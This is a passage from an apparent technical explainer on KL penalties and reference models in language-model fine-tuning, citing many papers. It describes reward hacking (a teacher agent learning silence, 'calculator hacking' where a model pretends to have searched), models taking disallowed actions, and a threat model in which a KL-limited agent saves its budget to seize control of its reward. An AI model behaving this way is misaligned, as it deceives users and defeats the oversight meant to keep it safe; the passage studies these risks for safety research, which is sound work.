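
During training, goblin mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. Only Nerdy responses earned the reward, so the spread to other responses must come from how the network generalizes. OpenAI also found the creature words in supervised training data for GPT-5.5. Since the SFT model usually serves as the reference, a habit that enters this data can become part of the next model's prior. OpenAI's account doesn't include the penalty strength, so we can't use it to confirm the numbers in the table.

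When a rare behaviour becomes common, it can look like a new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls this change "tail reweighting" and recommends sampling the base model many more times to see whether it already produced the behaviour.

### The KL cost of an unlikely behavior

If the reference model produces a behaviour with probability p, a policy that always produces it has a KL divergence from the reference of at least ln(1/p). This minimum is 6.9 nats for a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and 13.8 nats for 1 in a million.

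Doing it only some of the time costs much less.

| How often the policy does something the reference does once in 1,000 times | Minimum KL (nats) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 50% | 2.8 |
| 100% | 6.9 |

If a behavior becomes ten times more common, going from 0.1% to 1% of responses, this adds only about 0.014 nats to the KL, so a developer who monitors the KL would probably not notice. Averaging over prompts can hide much larger changes. If the policy always produces the behavior on one prompt in 10,000 and otherwise matches the reference, the average KL is about 0.0007 nats.

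### Why training may miss what the target would suppress

Real training suppresses a rare behavior much more slowly than the formula might suggest. In the simplest case, training adjusts a single number that sets the log-odds. If the behavior earns one unit less than everything else and training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, 1/p grows at a nearly constant rate. Reaching the target of 5 in 100 million therefore takes about 22,000 times as much training as going from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The push against the behavior weakens as it becomes rarer, because the policy samples it less often. The KL penalty slows the decline further by pulling the policy back toward the reference.

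When training uses a finite number of sampled responses, a rare behavior may never appear. A run that draws 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of including a behavior that occurs in 1 in a million responses. If the behavior never appears, the reward can't penalize it, and its probability changes only as a side effect of other updates.

Rare good behaviours have the same problem. *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often a group of samples misses a rare correct answer but still changes the policy. Suppose a common correct answer has a probability of 50%, a rare correct one 1%, and wrong answers 49%. A group of two has a 49% chance of containing both right and wrong answers but not the rare one. The chance is 85% for a group of 16 and 8% for a group of 256. Small groups often contain only right or only wrong answers, so they provide no learning signal,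 while very large groups usually include the rare answer. At typical group sizes, many updates reinforce only the common answer. The paper shows that correct answers missing from the sample can then become less likely, even as the total probability of being correct grows.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* measured how a behaviour's rarity in pretraining affects whether RL learns it, using small models trained from scratch on text puzzles. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in a few games the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failures with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The pretraining games included this switch at different rates, and the models were then trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer,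 none of 90 runs did. Training even cut the models' probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key, which usually works.

The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins. Runs had even odds of learning it when that number was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

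If the same threshold of 35 groups applies to a rare exploit that wrongly earns a high reward, we can estimate how much training the model would need to learn it. An exploit with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in 1.6% of groups of 16 responses. Reaching 35 such groups would take about 2,200 groups, or 35,000 responses, which is a modest amount of training. An exploit with a probability of 1 in a million would take about 35 million responses. These figures are rough because the threshold also depends on the learning rate, the optimizer and the size of the model.

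Training can also affect behavior that the model never samples. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned a general habit of switching after failures. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) found that a general skill, finishing the answer, carried over between problems, but found no sign that problem-specific content did. Penalizing a rare bad behavior may therefore reduce it elsewhere if it is part of a general habit, but have much less effect if it depends on the details of one situation.

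### Rare behaviors in finished models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested whether safety-tuned models still give harmful answers if asked often enough. They used 313 harmful requests, worded plainly with no attempt to trick the model. For each request, they generated one response by always choosing the most likely next token, then drew 10,000 random samples. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful.

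| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single response | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

So for many requests, tuning left harmful answers with a low but nonzero probability. The judge's mistakes could account for some of the numbers in the last column. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer. The figures for Phi-4 and Olmo are lower, so its error rate on their answers was probably well below that, but the rate could differ between models. The figures also come from finished models, so they don't show how much tuning reduced the harmful answers or whether a KL penalty preserved them.

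The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reports that earlier versions of the model took actions they appeared to recognize as disallowed in fewer than 0.001% of interactions during Anthropic's internal testing. That is fewer than 1 in 100,000, so a test with a few thousand interactions would probably have missed this behavior.

### Forecasting behavior too rare to test for

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of a rare behaviour without waiting for the original model to produce it. Researchers sample from an altered model that shows the behaviour more often, then weight each sample by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer 20% of the time, and each of these answers is 2,000 times less likely under the original. The estimate for the original model is 0.2/2,000, or 1 in 10,000.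 Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of this size from about 500 samples. They also found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared two ways of estimating these probabilities on small models. Importance sampling, which here meant searching for inputs that lead to the rare output, did better than extrapolating from the model's internal scores, and both did better than plain sampling. Wu and Hilton point out that training could also minimize such an estimate directly. This would provide a signal against behavior that never appears in the samples, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning provides none.

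Estimating the risk of a whole deployment also requires knowing how the probability varies across queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure the probability that each test query produces the behavior, even if it never occurs in the test, and extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries. The method assumes that −ln p, where p is the probability for the riskiest query in a set, falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, suppose the riskiest query in a typical set of 100 has a probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has 1 in 10,000. −ln p then falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by another third, so the forecast probability for the riskiest query is about 0.2% in a set of 10,000 and 1.7% in a set of 100,000.

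Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic's Claude models, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. On requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline. It did better on multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions such as seeking power, where its probability forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that users' queries would resemble the test queries.

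Real conversations help with the second problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with earlier OpenAI models and had a new model write the next response. Across 60 comparisons, the predicted and actual rates of misbehavior correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated and real environments.

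Simulation also needs enough conversations to catch rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing among 1 million simulated ones. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for this afterward. The estimate will still depend on the choice of prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the probability of extreme resource use in 12 models and found large differences between prompt distributions as well as between models.

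### Staying near a predictor of humans

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why a small KL divergence from a reference model trained on human text may not keep a model from doing things people would never do.

KL(agent‖people) can be large even when KL(people‖predictor) and KL(agent‖predictor) are both small. Training a predictor on people's behavior makes KL(people‖predictor) small, and fine-tuning with a penalty keeps KL(agent‖predictor) small. Suppose people never do X, and the predictor gives X a probability of 1 in 1,000. KL(people‖predictor) is only 0.001 nats, so the predictor is very accurate by the usual measure. An agent that does X once in 1,000 times can match the predictor exactly, yet KL(agent‖people) is infinite. For an agent that always does X, KL(agent‖predictor) can still be as low as 6.9 nats.

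The predictor's mistake is reasonable. Its finite data can't establish with certainty what people would do in a situation that has never come up, so a careful Bayesian predictor assigns some probability to many possibilities, including false ones.

An agent may also incur the penalty for a departure only once. Suppose the predictor assigns 99.9% probability to the hypothesis that people never do X in some new situation, and 0.1% to the hypothesis that they always do. The agent's first X incurs a penalty of 6.9 nats. That X also rules out the first hypothesis, so the predictor then assigns X a probability of 1 every time, and the agent can repeat it a thousand times with no further penalty.

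The main theorem applies this argument to Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian predictor that considers every computable way of predicting. The predictor gives each program a prior weight of 2^(−length), with length in bits, so shorter programs start with more weight. Any program that predicts what people do can be extended with an instruction to switch, after some event E, to a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward. If the instruction adds Δ bits, the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Until E happens, both programs make the same predictions, so data cannot change their relative weights. When E happens, the predictor therefore still gives the switch a probability of at least 2^(−Δ), and the agent can switch with a KL divergence of at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

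Δ includes the code needed to describe the reward, the event and a search for a good policy, plus a number that depends on how much reward the agent aims for and how probable its history was. One can choose the aim to keep this number simple. Δ doesn't depend directly on how long the agent acts or how much data the predictor has seen. With more data, some simple events are no longer unprecedented, but there are always others still to come, such as reaching a time step with a short description, like the trillionth. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. An agent could imitate the predictor until such an event and save its KL budget for afterward.

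The theorem shows that such a policy exists, but only a very capable optimizer would find it. The danger also depends on near-maximal reward being bad for people. The paper's main example is an agent that can get the highest reward permanently only by seizing control of how people assign it.

How worrying the bound is depends on the KL budget. If the added code takes 1,000 bits, the switch could use up to 693 nats. That is far more than the 10 nats Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short continuation, but over a million tokens it averages less than 0.0007 nats per token. The switch is a one-time KL penalty only if the predictor can condition on what the agent has already done. A chat model that begins every conversation with an empty context would incur the penalty each time, so the argument applies most directly to long-running agents with a continuous history.

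Other constraints have this problem too, and some are worse than KL. Total variation distance is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a limit of 0.01 on it, an agent could spend 1% of its time doing whatever earns the most reward, even if people would never do it and the reference is a perfect model of them. A finite limit on KL at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference, because any chance of taking them would make the KL infinite.

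### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a real model by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model without instruction tuning, played the student and also served as the reference model. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1, and the teacher's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token transcript.

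The first attempt used a fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the penalty was too small to restrain it, and a penalty large enough to do so prevented the agent from learning at all. So the next attempt used a hard limit built into the policy, with a total budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and scores 0.5, and empty turns are short, so many of them fit into one transcript. The agent used much of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral gave further silence a high probability, so staying silent added little KL divergence. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more turns. With 10 nats, it couldn't guarantee silence, but it used almost the whole budget to make silence more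 likely and left many turns empty.

In comparisons of paired transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the untrained model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 84.7%. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the KL budget halved the average KL per token, but the share of empty turns stayed about the same at 10 nats and rose at 20. The researchers conclude that developers should watch the total KL rather than the average per token.

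Since e^10 is about 22,000, a policy within 10 nats of Mixtral could always do something that Mixtral does once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly answers a student with silence in even one in 22,000 real conversations. If they are right, the agent is farther from the human data than from the model of it. They didn't measure how often this happens, and web text may contain transcripts with blank turns for other reasons, such as formatting errors.

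The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent accepting a one-time penalty to move a predictor into a simple pattern that earns a high reward. It doesn't test the claim that reward-maximizing behavior is likely to be simple because it maximizes reward, since silence is simple whatever reward it earns. The researchers report results from six trained agents, having discarded a seventh that had learned too little. They say that both Mixtral and their training were too weak to show the full failure, and that Solomonoff induction is an unrealistic model of machine learning. They still think the result is a warning about systems whose predictions become more careful and allow for more possibilities.

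### A predictor that asks for help

They propose using a pessimistic predictor from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), by Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda. It keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one plausible hypothesis gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.5 each. The predictor gives them 0.5 and 0.3. These add up to 0.8, and in the remaining 20% of cases a person chooses the action.

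If the true description of people's behavior is in the plausible set, the predictor never gives an action a higher probability than people do. The agent's KL from people is then no larger than its KL from the predictor, so a limit on the KL from the predictor also applies to the KL from people. If people would never do X, an agent with a finite KL can't do it either. Cohen and colleagues describe this as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

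To keep the truth in the set with high probability, the predictor must retain even fairly unlikely hypotheses, which makes it ask for help more often. The need for help declines over time, and the sum of the cubes of the help probabilities is finite, but this still allows many requests. For example, if the probability at step t were t^(−0.4), the sum of the cubes would be finite, but the agent would ask about 6,600 times in its first million steps.

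The main difficulty is that nobody knows a practical way to build such a predictor, so Cohen and colleagues couldn't test it. They think several separately trained models could approximate the set of hypotheses, but where a catastrophe is possible, they are reluctant to rely on this without a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. Staying close to human behavior could also limit how far an agent can surpass people. The guarantee covers only things that the people in the data would never do, which is weak protection if the data come from the open web.

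*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related method that works with existing models. It draws a response from one of several models at random, then accepts or rejects it. The probability of acceptance is the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give the response, divided by the average over all the models. If the method rejects R responses in a row, it gives no answer. With s = 1, the numerator is the lowest probability, much as in the pessimistic predictor.

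Suppose one of three models has a hidden fault that makes it give a dangerous response half the time, while the other two give it one time in a million. When this response is sampled, the method with s = 2 accepts it about 6 times in a million. Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined.

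The method chooses among responses from finished models and doesn't train a policy against a reward, so it doesn't provide the pessimistic reference that Cohen's proposal requires. It also can't remove a rare behaviour that all the models share. It works well only if the safe models often give similar probabilities to the same responses. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which the response distributions of even harmless language models overlapped very little. With so little overlap, the method would usually give no answer.

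## Replacing, combining and updating the reference model

If the reference acts as a prior, replacing it should change the tuned model by a predictable amount. With the same reward and β, the log-odds formula implies that the target's log-odds between two responses shift by the same amount as the reference's. In the earlier question with answers A and B, one reference gave B odds of 1 to 9 and another gave it odds of 9 to 1, so B's odds under the two resulting targets differ by a factor of 81 at every β. When the penalty is weak enough, both targets give B a probability close to 100%, so the probabilities are nearly equal even though the odds still differ by that factor.

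### Several references at once

A developer may have several candidate references, such as one model that is good at code and another that is good at conversation. One way to use them all is to penalize the policy's divergence from each, with weights α_k that sum to 1:

E[r(y)] − β · Σ_k α_k · KL(π‖π_k).

Every KL term contains the same ln π, so the weighted sum is the average of ln π(y) − Σ_k α_k · ln π_k(y) over the policy's responses. Apart from a constant, that is the divergence from a single combined distribution, and the target becomes

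π*(y) ∝ π_1(y)^(α_1) · π_2(y)^(α_2) · … · exp( r(y)/β ).

The prior is now a weighted geometric mean of the references. If any reference with a positive weight gives a response zero probability, so does the target.

With the forward KL, Σ_k α_k · KL(π_k‖π), the references affect the solution only through their weighted average, π_avg. The optimum has the same form as with one reference, β · π_avg(y) / (λ − r(y)), and a response needs only one reference that allows it. (A developer can also use π_avg as the reference in an ordinary reverse-KL penalty.)

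Suppose two reference models both give answer A 60% of the time. The first gives B 39.9% of the time and C 0.1%, while the second gives B 0.1% and C 39.9%. The table shows the combined prior when both models have equal weight.

| Way of combining | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Harmonic mean | 99.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The average keeps what each reference is good at, while the geometric mean keeps mostly what they have in common, which is useful when one reference may be faulty. For example, if one of three otherwise identical models gives a dangerous response half the time and the other two give it one time in a million, the average gives that response a probability of 17%, and the geometric mean about 1 in 10,000. But a reward can still override a combined prior. If the reward wrongly favors the response by one unit and β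 = 0.1, the geometric mean's target produces it 69% of the time, compared with 2% if only a sound model had served as the reference. The pessimistic imitator, which uses the lowest plausible probability, would give more protection.

In DPO, the reference enters the loss as an offset, which is its log-odds for the preferred response over the rejected one. When several references are combined by a geometric mean, the offset is the weighted average of theirs. If two references have equal weight, and one gives the preferred response 20 times the probability of the rejected one while the other does the reverse, their offsets cancel and the policy learns from that pair as if it had no reference. Tendencies that all the references share, such as giving shorter responses higher probability, don't cancel.

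### Do more references help?

*Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (Wu and Echarghaoui, 2025) tests multi-reference preference optimization (MRPO), an extension of DPO. MRPO is derived by maximizing a lower bound on the objective, which leads to the harmonic mean in the table. This mean is close to the lowest probability that any reference gives. The paper also tests a simpler method, MDPO, which computes the DPO loss separately for each reference and takes a weighted average.

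Both methods need weights for the references. The original scheme computes new weights for every training pair, giving more weight to references whose probabilities for the two responses differ more. Wu and Echarghaoui object that this tunes the weights on the same labeled pair as the loss. The formula uses the absolute difference, though, so the weights don't depend on which response the raters preferred. Wu and Echarghaoui's own schemes set the weights from held-out data or from the previous batch, or pick one reference per batch, favoring those that have recently improved accuracy.

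The experiments used a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters as the policy, trained on 5,000 preference pairs, and seven reference models from five families, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The score was the share of held-out pairs in which the policy gave the preferred response the higher average log-probability per token. On the safety dataset SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO with a single reference beat every combination for six of the seven references. On UltraFeedback, one combination had a higher average score than the single references, but the error bars were wide. The original weighting scheme failed within five batches on UltraFeedback because the gradients stopped being valid numbers.

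Their choice of single reference also made little difference. Wu and Echarghaoui conclude that the reference mainly keeps the text coherent and that the preference data mostly determine the result. They compare it to ridge regression, a statistical method that pulls every coefficient toward zero even though nobody believes the true values are all zero.

This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because their score doesn't measure the quality of the text that the policies write. In Chen's and Liu's DPO experiments, ranking accuracy kept rising while the answers got worse, and Liu found that swapping the reference changed answer quality by several points. Training was also short, at 100 or 200 updates. The result is decent evidence that a mixture isn't worthwhile for ranking pairs with a small model, but weak evidence that the choice of reference doesn't matter.

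### A reference that moves

Suppose a developer trains to the exact optimum, makes the result the new reference, and trains again with the same reward and β. The second round multiplies π_ref(y) · exp(r/β) by exp(r/β) once more. After n rounds the policy is

π_n(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp( n · r(y)/β ),

which is the target of a single round with a penalty of β/n. Each reset therefore weakens the original prior. The table follows the three answers from the earlier example, with reference probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2, through four rounds at β = 1.

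| Round | A | B | C | KL from the previous round (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 2.54 |

The divergences from one round to the next add up to only 0.76 nats, less than a third of the final distance from the original model. A developer who monitors only the KL from the current reference would badly underestimate the total drift. Overoptimization can also return over repeated rounds, since four rounds at a safe β are equivalent to one round at a quarter of that β.

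The equivalence holds only if every round reaches its optimum. In practice, training stops before the optimum, and resetting the reference then makes random errors from training part of the prior. Suppose the original reference gives two equally good answers 50% each, and noise in training moves the policy to 90% and 10%. A fixed reference would keep pulling the policy back toward an even split, but after a reset the KL penalty pulls it toward 90% and 10%.

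Resets also appear to have an effect that a smaller β does not. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that replacing the reference after each round worked better than dividing β by the round number, although the two schedules have identical exact targets. The difference must therefore come from how training moves toward the target.

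### Updating the reference during DPO

The DPO loss suggests one such explanation. In the earlier example, the reference favored the worse response by 20 to 1. By the time the policy had reduced this to 2 to 1, the weight on the pair had fallen from 0.50 to 0.09. Copying the policy into the reference then returns the weight to 0.50, so training corrects the ranking, which is still wrong, as strongly as it did at the start.

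Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tested two kinds of update. A hard update copies the policy into the reference every τ steps. A soft update blends the two models' parameters after every step:

new reference = α · policy + (1 − α) · old reference.

With α = 0.6, one of the paper's standard settings, the original SFT model's share of the reference falls to about 1 in 10,000 after ten steps. From then on, the reference is in effect a very recent version of the policy, so each pair's weight stays near one half and the loss includes almost no comparison with the original SFT model.

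They applied these updates to DPO, to IPO and to KTO, a loss that learns from responses labeled good or bad. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama 3 8B with α = 0.8 and τ = 32.

| Starting model | Loss | Fixed reference | Soft updates | Hard updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | DPO | 18.2 | 27.3 | 27.7 |
| SFT | IPO | 14.4 | 29.5 | 28.1 |
| SFT | KTO | 14.2 | 14.7 | 16.5 |
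| Instruction-tuned | DPO | 40.3 | 43.5 | 42.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | IPO | 35.6 | 43.6 | 42.6 |
| Instruction-tuned | KTO | 33.1 | 37.9 | 41.3 |

The gains for the SFT model with DPO and IPO are very large, but the comparison isn't well controlled, because Gorbatovski and colleagues copied the set-up of the *SimPO* paper and took its fixed-reference scores instead of rerunning those methods. When Yuan and colleagues trained a Llama 3 8B SFT model with ordinary DPO, it scored 24.3 on the same benchmark. If that is a fairer baseline, the gain for DPO is about three points instead of nine. On Arena-Hard, a second benchmark, hard updates barely changed the instruction-tuned DPO model's score (32.6 before and 32.4 after).

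The results on Pythia models were more mixed. GPT-4 compared outputs from DPO with a moving reference against outputs from ordinary DPO on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts, for three model sizes and both kinds of update. The moving reference won more comparisons than it lost in eight of these twelve cases. For the largest model (12 billion parameters), it lost slightly more than it won on summaries with both kinds of update.

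Gorbatovski and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model at several values of β and had GPT-4 rate its answers to 150 provocative prompts. Ratings were similar with the fixed and moving references while the policy stayed near the SFT model. As the policy moved farther away, ratings fell sooner with the fixed reference, which also had a lower best rating. This result is interesting for the theory because lowering β with a fixed reference could not match the moving one, although the exact solutions would be the same.

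They attribute the difference to DPO often shifting probability from both responses in a pair to text outside the data. The loss flattens as the margin grows, which they suggest makes this shift hard to reverse. Updating the reference model restores the loss's curvature. In a toy problem with 100 random seeds, ordinary DPO moved probability onto sequences outside the data, and both kinds of update reduced this shift. The mechanism is plausible, but it is specific to DPO and would not explain why resets help in reinforcement learning, where the policy's own samples reveal any drift into strange text.

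### Resets in long reinforcement learning runs

GRPO, as originally described, trains in stages and replaces the reference with the latest policy at each stage. Mroueh's proof that the success rate ends above the reference's then applies to every stage, at least for exact optimization. Replacing the reference doesn't help with a problem that the first reference never solves, because the success rate on that problem stays at zero after any number of resets.

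*ProRL* made the resets well known. Its run lasted more than 2,000 steps, and the final model beat its 1.5-billion-parameter starting model by about 15 points on mathematics, 14 on code and 55 on logic puzzles. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), ordinary training stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL comes to dominate the objective. This is expected near the optimum of the penalized objective, where one more nat of drift increases the penalty as much as the reward. A reset returns the penalty to zero and moves the optimum farther from the starting model.

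A related report from Nvidia, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), describes resets prompted by problems in training. When the team simply extended the first run, its validation score on programming contest problems dropped sharply. At other times, progress stopped and the KL from the reference suddenly jumped. The team responded by replacing the reference and clearing the optimizer's state, the running averages that set the size of each update. Either change could have restored stability. A sudden jump in KL also looks more like a breakdown in training than a policy settling at its optimum.

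The large gains in *ProRL* came from the whole recipe, including its broad mix of tasks, so they don't measure the effect of the resets alone. But they show that a policy can keep improving after its original prior has lost most of its influence. Weakening the prior this way is less dangerous when rewards come from automatic checks than when they come from a reward model.

### A larger reference with a smaller model's tuning

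One can also change the reference after training. A tuned policy divided by its reference equals exp(r/β)/Z, so the ratio contains what tuning taught, separate from what the reference already knew. Eric Mitchell, Rafael Rafailov and colleagues used this in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023). Their method, emulated fine-tuning, applies a small model's ratio to a large model that has only been pretrained:

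π(y) ∝ π_ref,large(y) · π_tuned,small(y) / π_ref,small(y).

If the reward were the same for both sizes, this would be exactly the target that the large model would have had.

Suppose tuning raises the small reference's accuracy on a question from 30% to 40%, which multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 1.56. If the large reference is right 80% of the time, applying the same factor raises its odds from 4 to 6.2. The emulated model is then right 86% of the time, and almost all of that accuracy comes from the large reference.

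Mitchell and colleagues combined models of different sizes within the Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with GPT-4 as the judge. A larger pretrained model mainly made the answers more factual, while a larger tuned model mainly made them more helpful. This is one of the clearest demonstrations that the two factors in the formula for π* contribute different things, though the separation isn't perfect. The method works one token at a time, so it has the same approximation error as decoding-time realignment, which also mixes the scores of two models. The small model's ratio may also reflect its own limits, since a small model can't learn a preference that depends on a distinction it can't detect.

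### The same recipe on another base model

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) seems to give an extreme example of dependence on the starting model. The researchers trained several models on mathematics with rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a standard set of problems.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
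|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct formatting only | 13.8 |

The same uninformative rewards often did nothing for Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models.

The penalized objective can't explain the gain from random rewards. If the reward is a coin flip unrelated to the response, every response has the same expected reward, so the target is the reference model itself. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update, which they argue creates a bias toward responses that are already likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had an unusual habit of reasoning in computer code without running it, and this habit correlated with correct answers. It appeared in 65% of responses before training and in more than 90% afterward, even with uninformative rewards. The same bias would not improve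 a model that had no useful habit to amplify.

Later papers questioned how much of the gain came from better reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving it the first 60% of each MATH-500 question. The model completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B, so it had very probably seen the test during pretraining. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Nikhil Chandak, Shashwat Goel and Ameya Prabhu argued in 2025 that several papers of this kind had understated the scores of the untuned Qwen models. If so, part of the gain came from the model learning to answer in a format that the test accepts.

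These criticisms weaken the claim about rewards but strengthen the one about starting models, because memorized answers and awkward formatting are also properties a model has before fine-tuning. A result on one model family may therefore not carry over to another. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the KL reference, because the families differ in their starting weights and the proposed mechanism works through clipping, which runs without a reference model also use.

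### Changing the data behind the reference

Developers can also shape the prior by changing the pretraining data. The log-odds formula implies that if this makes a bad response ten times less likely relative to the alternatives, and the reward is unchanged, the response's odds in the target also fall by a factor of ten, at any β. This works even if the reward doesn't detect the behavior, which matters for behaviors too rare to appear in training samples.

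In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues automatically scored pretraining text and marked each passage as good or bad. They trained the model on both kinds, then sampled from it after the "good" marker. This reduced unwanted output, such as offensive text, up to tenfold compared with ordinary pretraining, and worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same feedback. The model still learned language from the bad text, but the marker kept that text out of the distribution a developer would use as a reference.

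Tice and colleagues instead changed the subject matter of the pretraining data. Training on more documents about well-behaved AI reduced their measure of misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. Post-training narrowed the difference between their models but did not remove it. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the reference model, because changing the pretraining data also changes the starting weights. An experiment could separate the two effects by starting every run from the same weights and penalizing divergence from references pretrained on different data.

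### Holding a model near a safe one

A reference model can also defend against emergent misalignment, the broad misbehavior that can follow from training on insecure code or other narrow sets of bad examples. This is a risk for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (David Kaczér and colleagues, 2025) compares safeguards for such a service. One adds a KL penalty toward the original, safe model to the customer's supervised training.

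The penalty greatly reduced the broad misbehavior but also interfered with some harmless tasks that require answers unlike the original model's. Strong priors usually involve this trade-off, because a penalty on divergence doesn't distinguish harmful changes from useful ones. Another of their safeguards mixes ordinary safe examples into the customer's data, which adds evidence for good behavior without directly opposing what the customer wants to teach.

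The choice of prompts matters here as much as β. A KL penalty computed only on the customer's own prompts would protect other conversations only to the extent that its effect generalizes to them. A provider could also compute the penalty on a broad set of ordinary prompts, which would leave the policy freer on the customer's task. The defense needs a fixed reference, because if the provider reset the reference to the latest policy, any misbehavior already learned would become part of the new prior.

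### When the reference is too sure of itself

All of these methods assume that the reference's probabilities are sensible where the policy needs them. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found a common case where this assumption fails. They studied simulated robots whose reference policy imitates a few expert demonstrations. In each situation, a neural network computes the mean μ_0 and variance σ_0² of the reference's normal distribution over actions.

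In situations unlike the demonstrations, the network should be unsure, but its variance shrank toward zero instead. It was most confident where it knew least. If the policy has the same variance and a mean of μ, its KL divergence from the reference is

(μ − μ_0)² / (2σ_0²).

For a difference in means of 0.5, the KL is 12.5 nats at a variance of 0.01 and 125 nats at 0.001. The gradient also grows tenfold. The penalty therefore forces the policy to match the reference's outputs in the situations where those outputs are poor.

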